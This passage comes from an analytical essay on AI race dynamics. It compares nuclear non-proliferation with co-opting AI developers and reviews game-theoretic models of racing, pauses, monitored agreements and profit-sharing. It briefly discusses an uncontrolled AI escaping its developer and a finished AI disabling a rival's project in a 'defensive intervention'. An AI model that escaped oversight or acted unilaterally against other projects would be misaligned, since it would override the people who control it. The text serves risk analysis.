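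A supplier also has less leverage when the customer can buy elsewhere. The United States has lost much of its share of the nuclear market, and some studies that Miller cites found that competition between suppliers lowers their standards. A proposed American agreement with Saudi Arabia includes a path to enriching uranium up to 20%, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Saudi officials have threatened to get a bomb if Iran does, and the country has refused the IAEA's stricter inspection rules. AI companies could end up offering similarly generous terms if a rival could get a comparable model elsewhere.

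### Who joined and who stayed out

About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, making it one of the most widely joined agreements in history. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea says it has left, although its legal status is unclear. All of these countries except South Sudan have nuclear weapons. The countries most determined to have a bomb were the least willing to accept the treaty's offer, and an AI leader would have the same problem with reckless holdouts.

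Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't guarantee restraint. Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued weapons while they were members. But South Africa dismantled its bombs and then joined in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine assurances about its borders, and Russia later invaded. A developer that had to shut down its project before receiving what the leader promised would have reason to worry that the leader would break its promise too.

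It is hard to say how much restraint the offer itself produced. Most members had neither the means nor much desire to build a bomb, so they gave up little by signing. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons, but many of them also had powerful allies. When governments did stop a weapons programme under foreign pressure, as in South Korea and Taiwan, the offer mattered mainly because the United States could withdraw it.

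Some countries have also used force, which has been about as unreliable as persuasion. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by secretly developing enrichment. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and the Belfer Center wrote that policymakers were still debating whether Iran could and would rebuild.

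### Why AI may be harder

A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can weigh. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* explains that the IAEA watches for quantities as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Unlike a country supplying plutonium, an AI developer can give away copies of a model's weights without depleting its own supply, and inspectors can't count those copies.

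The contrast is smaller for equipment. Governments can hide enrichment plants fairly easily, and most countries that developed the necessary centrifuges themselves did so undetected. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they may be easier to monitor, at least while dangerous AI still requires that much computing power.

There are also fewer than 200 states, and new ones rarely appear. Miller counts only 17 that have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954. By contrast, employees who disagree with an AI developer can start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. A nuclear weapons programme usually takes years, which gives other governments time to discover it and negotiate, while AI developers can catch up with each other in months.

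Persuading a developer to give up an AI it can't control should be easier in one respect than persuading a government to give up a bomb, because the government would lose protection that such an AI doesn't provide. But a developer that expects to keep control of its AI will value it much as a government values a bomb.

The most important difference is what happens after a failure. Seven of the 17 countries in Miller's count got the bomb, and the world has coped because their leaders want to survive and other nuclear powers can threaten them. North Korea has had nuclear weapons for about twenty years without using one in war. An uncontrolled AI may have no territory or population to threaten, and its developer may be unable to stop it. Other governments could still deter a country from building such a system, but once the system had escaped, retaliating against that country would not stop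 it.

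## Models of the AI race when some developers stay out

The formula for the chance that someone fails treats each developer's chance of failure as fixed. But developers take more risks when they fear losing to a rival, so winning over one of them can change how the others behave. Economists have recently built several models of this effect. No AI race has finished yet, so the models use assumed numbers. They are more useful for explaining why an offer might work than for predicting how well it would work.

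### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models a race among several equal labs. It begins with an AI that can do machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them hoped to earn. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

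Slower development gives safety research more time. Let V be the danger that the labs would remove if they all took one month longer. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which for small amounts is nearly the same as the probability of a catastrophe.) Each of the N labs causes an equal part of the danger, so a lab that waits alone removes only V/N. Waiting also has two costs for that lab, as fractions of what it expects to earn:

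- r, because money next month is worth less than money now. Gan sets this at 0.25% a month.
- κ(N − 1)π/N, because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. Here κ measures how strongly a month's head start affects the odds, about 7.5%, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

The lab waits only if V/N is at least the sum of the two costs, which means V must be at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

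With three labs, the prize is half of the total, so the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. With two labs, the prize is 60% of the total, because one fewer lab has other business to count, and the hurdle is 0.5% plus 4.5%, or 5.0% a month. A common rule makes every lab wait together, so no lab's odds change, the whole of V counts, and the hurdle is only r.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
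|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing one of three labs helps a good deal, but a common rule helps far more. However, the labs seem very unlikely to accept the rule in the last row, since they would have to nearly stop capability research for years. If the rule may delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, it can reduce the risk to 47% at best, only a little better than having one lab fewer.

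Gan's comparison of three labs with two removes the third lab together with its chips. A buyer would keep those chips, so the comparison doesn't model a buyout. Under the model's formula, a lab with twice the computing power that still spent half of it on research would finish in about 14 months rather than 18. The buyer could use the extra chips to serve customers instead, but the purchase wouldn't require that.

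Gan also assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so the fall from 75% to 53% comes entirely from slower racing. In the earlier formula, fewer developers meant fewer chances of failure, while everyone's behaviour stayed the same. A real buyout could both slow the race and reduce the chances of failure. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the hurdle for two labs is 7.5%, so the remaining labs slow down less. The total risk still falls in the cases Gan checked, because there are fewer labs to cause it.

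### Restraint, audits and shared findings

In the model, if one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace on its own, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve, and about the same as if the lab had disappeared.

Better safety methods also reduce the risk by less than they otherwise would, because the labs respond by racing harder. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if nobody changed pace, but it falls only to 66% once the labs speed up. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34% of the benefit. Peltzman similarly argued that drivers offset the benefit of safer cars by taking more risks, but here most of the benefit remains. A leader that shares its safety methods with racing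 rivals should therefore expect a smaller reduction in risk, not an increase.

The White House accord requires controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It could still lower the risk by making labs devote more resources to safety. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall to 54% if the labs raced and to 4% if they followed a common rule. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

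Complete openness slows the labs to the pace set by the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each lab's research would also speed up everyone's AI, so the lab would have to weigh all the danger it caused instead of a third of it.

This is a poor argument for publishing dangerous methods. Gan points out that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals read what they publish. The model also has a fixed number of labs, so it leaves out the danger from new developers who could use published findings to join the race.

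The model's inputs are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so the model isn't evidence that they would. In a milder version, where racing carries a 25% risk, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The hurdle for a racing lab is then 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. But surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, and below about 12% the model can't reproduce its starting assumption.

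### Sharing what the winner gains

Labs in Gan's model hurry mainly because they want the prize. If speed didn't affect which lab won, they would spend only 0.33% of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. In the milder version, the risk would fall from 25% to about 10%.

Three labs could get much the same result by swapping shares until each would get a third of the prize, whichever lab won. This supports Karnofsky's equity deals more strongly than the earlier example of a single rival with a stake in Magma. The swap requires no purchase or speed limit, but all three labs have to take part, and their leaders have to care mainly about money.

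The idea of sharing the gains also appears in an older model by Armstrong and colleagues, published in a journal in 2016, in which each team chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the chance that the world avoids disaster. A team's enmity, e, is how bad it considers a rival's victory, on a scale where a disaster is 1. If the teams know each other's abilities and the best team leads the second by Δ, the winner chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

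If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the winner's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would reduce that to 20%. More teams mean smaller leads, which raises the risk. With enmity at 0.5, abilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and full safety taking 1 off a team's ability, the chance of disaster is 23% with two teams, 32% with three and 65% with ten. Going from three teams to two cuts the risk by a little over a quarter. The reduction in Gan's model is similar, although the two models have little in common.

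Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. The losers then mind losing less. If the winner gives away a fraction τ, and the firms consider those donations as bad as d on the same scale, the effective enmity becomes:

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

If the winner gives away half and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the chance of disaster with two firms falls from 23% to 13%. If the winner gives away everything, the firms have no reason to cut corners and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Both firms would be better off signing even this pledge as long as d is no more than about 0.4, because they lose the profits but are much more likely to survive. The benefit of signing grows with the number of competitors, because a race with more firms is more dangerous to begin with.

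The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues chose this condition because otherwise a firm could stay out and still benefit from the safety created by the others' commitments. As with a buyer's offer to purchase both rivals or neither, a single holdout cancels the arrangement for everyone, and so would a new developer that declined to sign. The winner might also have become powerful enough to ignore the courts. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would have a strong interest in finding pledges they can trust, which is true, but they might not find any.

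*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) comes closer to modelling co-option, because it includes partnerships in which labs share intellectual property and work together. Suppose an AI costs I to build, has probability q of being safe, and is worth V if it is safe. The lab that deploys second receives a share S of the value. Deploying first is the better choice once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)q).

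If I is 1 and q is 80%, a lab whose rival will get 10% of the value prefers to go first once the AI is worth more than 1.56. If the rival will get 40%, the AI has to be worth more than 6.25. Sharing more of the value also prevents a particularly bad kind of race, in which labs deploy at an expected loss. If each lab would lose 5 from an unsafe AI and the second lab gets 10%, going first has a positive expected return only when the AI is worth more than 2.78. Between 1.56 and 2.78, each lab would still deploy, because it would suffer from its rival's disaster anyway. With a 40% share, going first has a positive expected return above 4.17, and neither lab prefers to go first until the AI is worth more than 6.25.

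To form these partnerships, the labs have to agree how to divide their intellectual property, write a contract without revealing secrets before they sign, and set up ways to check on each other. Having few labs makes cheating easier to notice, but each deal still has to be negotiated and monitored.

### A follower that does not join

In the models so far, every lab is subject to the same rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign developer that is six months behind and doesn't have to obey anyone else's rules. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's discoveries, which initially account for 81% of its progress.

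If the leader stops, a follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch up, because the closer it gets, the less there is left to copy. In a simplified version of the model, copying closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and the follower's own research adds a constant amount of progress. If copying initially contributes u times as much as the follower's own research, catching up takes ln(1 + u)/δ months. With u at 3.9 and δ at 13.2%, that is 12 months, double the original lead, so the leader can pause on its own for up to a year without being overtaken.

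How much the pause improves safety depends on what happens when the leader finishes development. In the main version of Gan's model, the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes. In the alternative version, the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too.

| | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | If both developments run to completion |
|---|---|---|
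| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The figures of 7% and 79% describe the same two-year pause by the same two countries. The 7% depends on a finished AI being able to make the other country's project harmless at once, which Gan suggests it might do through a "defensive intervention". This is very close to a pivotal act, so the 7% assumes that the problem of the last holdout is solved. Without that assumption the figure is 79%, because the follower resumes its work after the pause, learns about safety half as fast as the leader, and causes most of the remaining danger.

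The truth is probably between the two. A country with a trustworthy superhuman AI could do a lot to protect itself and help the follower, as Karnofsky and Christiano hoped, but it is optimistic to assume that the danger would end as soon as the country had one. Somebody who believes the first column can reasonably concentrate on helping the leader reach superhuman AI safely, while a believer in the second has to worry about every later developer, including those too far behind to be in the race.

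The common rule for domestic labs lowered the risk to 6% when there was no foreign rival. With a foreign follower, labs keeping to that pace would lose the lead after about 14 months. At the best constant pace that keeps the leader ahead, its labs would spend 2.5% of their computing power on capability research. The risk would then be 57%, with 33 points coming from the follower, even if every domestic competitor were won over and the first arrival ended the danger.

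Some cautious rules increase the total risk. If the leader slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling, the risk from its own AI falls from 75% to 65%, but the total risk rises from 80% to 97%. Such a rule mostly slows the leader near the end, which lets the follower catch up just as AI becomes most dangerous. Spreading the delay over the whole period is better.

### Giving the follower better safety methods

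If both countries complete development, the leader has a strong reason to help the follower with safety. Gan compares three followers: one that learns about safety half as fast as the leader, one that learns equally fast, and one that learns half as fast but also adopts half of the leader's progress. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in each case.

| What the leader does | Follower learns half as fast | Follower learns equally fast | Follower adopts half of the leader's progress |
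|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for as long as it can stay ahead | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Slows down throughout and does more safety research | 90% | 51% | 35% |

Sharing safety methods with rivals helps a great deal if the leading developer also slows down, because there is then more knowledge to share and more time to use it before the dangerous stage. Sharing hardly helps if the leader keeps building AI as fast as it can, and slowing down is also worth far less without sharing.

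Even the best figure in the table is 35%, and these figures are probably too favourable to sharing, because the follower in the model sticks to a fixed path of development. A real follower might speed up when safety improves, as the racing labs did in Gan's other model.

The leader also has to share its safety methods without spreading its capability findings. Halving the rate at which the follower copies those findings would let the leader pause for 15 months instead of 12. If the first arrival ends the danger, that would cut the risk from 29% to 18%. Sharing access to a powerful model would have the opposite effect if the follower could distil it.

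### An agreement with a time limit

A pause by both countries would address the leader's fear of being overtaken, but either could secretly continue its work. Gan works out when neither would want to cheat. In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2, but if the other notices in time and resumes its own work, the cheater gets 1.0.

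If the chance of being caught in time is c, a country that cheats can expect 3.2 − 2.2c, compared with 2.5 from keeping the agreement. Cheating is no longer the better choice once c reaches about 32%, so inspectors don't need to catch most cheating to deter it. But at that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success, which is a high risk if one success would be a disaster.

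The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors also have to detect cheating. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later will advance faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. To keep the same chance of detecting a secret project, the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months, when the follower would need 6.9 months to catch up.

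The agreement lasts longer if it also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In a 36-month pause, this lowers the risk from 2.3% to 1.6% if the first arrival ends the danger. Both sides then gain more from keeping the agreement, so they are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. Applying the same proportional cut to the risk in the example extends the agreement to 25.5 months. Safety methods can therefore be useful as part of a bargain, as well as for making the rival's AI safer.

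These dates depend heavily on the invented payoffs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it means the countries never sign. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which would also rule out an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

The example also assumes a race is much less dangerous than in Gan's simulation, 40% rather than 80%. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to resume work wouldn't be believable. After about six months of safety research the threat becomes believable, but by month 10.4 the agreement is no longer worthwhile. The model also has only two countries, so neither has to worry about a third that never signed.

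### When self-interested firms slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two firms that care only about profit might slow down without a treaty or a law. In their model, each firm can develop AI at a speed of up to 1, while safety research advances at a steady speed g. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

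A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The result depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters happen during a race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no stable arrangement keeps them at the pace of safety research.
- Above (1 − g)α, they can keep to that pace, and a race in which both always go at full speed isn't stable.
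- In between, either outcome can last.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. The two boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, so firms facing a hazard of 0.3 will race. If safety research moves at 90% of the maximum speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same firms can pace themselves.

Faster safety research therefore encourages restraint here, whereas it encouraged racing in Gan's model. In Gan's model, safety research makes any given speed less dangerous, so the labs go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it raises the speed at which a firm can develop AI without any danger, so a firm that stays within that limit gives up less. Real safety research probably does some of both. A leader would do well to favour methods with a clear stopping point, since these are more like the research in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

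An agreement could do the most good in the middle range, where both firms would prefer to slow down but each will race if it expects the other to. They need only a good reason to believe each other, not a payment or a new technology. Below that range, a promise to slow down would hold only if something changed the incentives.

In the arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh study, however, the leader has to give up its lead. It waits while a firm that is behind keeps developing at full speed and catches up. The leader agrees only if it isn't too far beyond what safety research can handle. Otherwise the wait would be too long, and the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger.

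In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced AI. If two firms start level and one races alone, both face the same danger as if both had raced, so the other's restraint has no benefit. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own share of the danger, so one lab's restraint still achieved 27% of the gain from a common rule. If Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the truth, the leader should concentrate on co-opting the few developers near the front. It can approach slower developers later, but before they too pass the point that safety research can handle.

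Secrecy makes restraint harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after the rival releases a model, a firm can race in private and build a lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. With a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, as above, the delay can be about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Firms therefore need more openness when a race seems less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

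Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses its safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by lowering its safety level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can punish a rival that speeds up. Openness is therefore more likely to help if it continues throughout the race than if teams learn their rivals' positions only once.

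### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that developers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people play. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

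The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of money, or half that in a tie. But winners and tied players risked a setback that would make them lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27 each. But each player is tempted to break from mutual safety, because one who chooses Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival will win the whole prize with a setback risk of under 7%, and can expect about 103 units.

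The experiment supported neither hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players were no more careful with a 90% maximum risk than with a 60% one, and their general willingness to gamble didn't predict how they played. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if their rival had just chosen it.

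The evidence that people took more risks when they fell behind comes from the same unplanned search and is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were lower for each extra step of lead, by about a quarter in one analysis (p = 0.048) and about a fifth in another (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated odds instead rose with the player's lead. Fear of falling behind may well drive real developers, but this experiment is only slight evidence that it does.

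Setbacks in the game also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a reckless AI developer could harm careful ones too. The players had only a few pounds at stake, rather than a company or a country's security. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, with language models as the players, and reports that their strategies were more extreme than people's.

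Even so, if developers share any of these players' tendency to copy a rival, a leader that visibly slows down may get some restraint in return before it signs any deal. A holdout that visibly races would lead others to race too, including developers that had been willing to wait.
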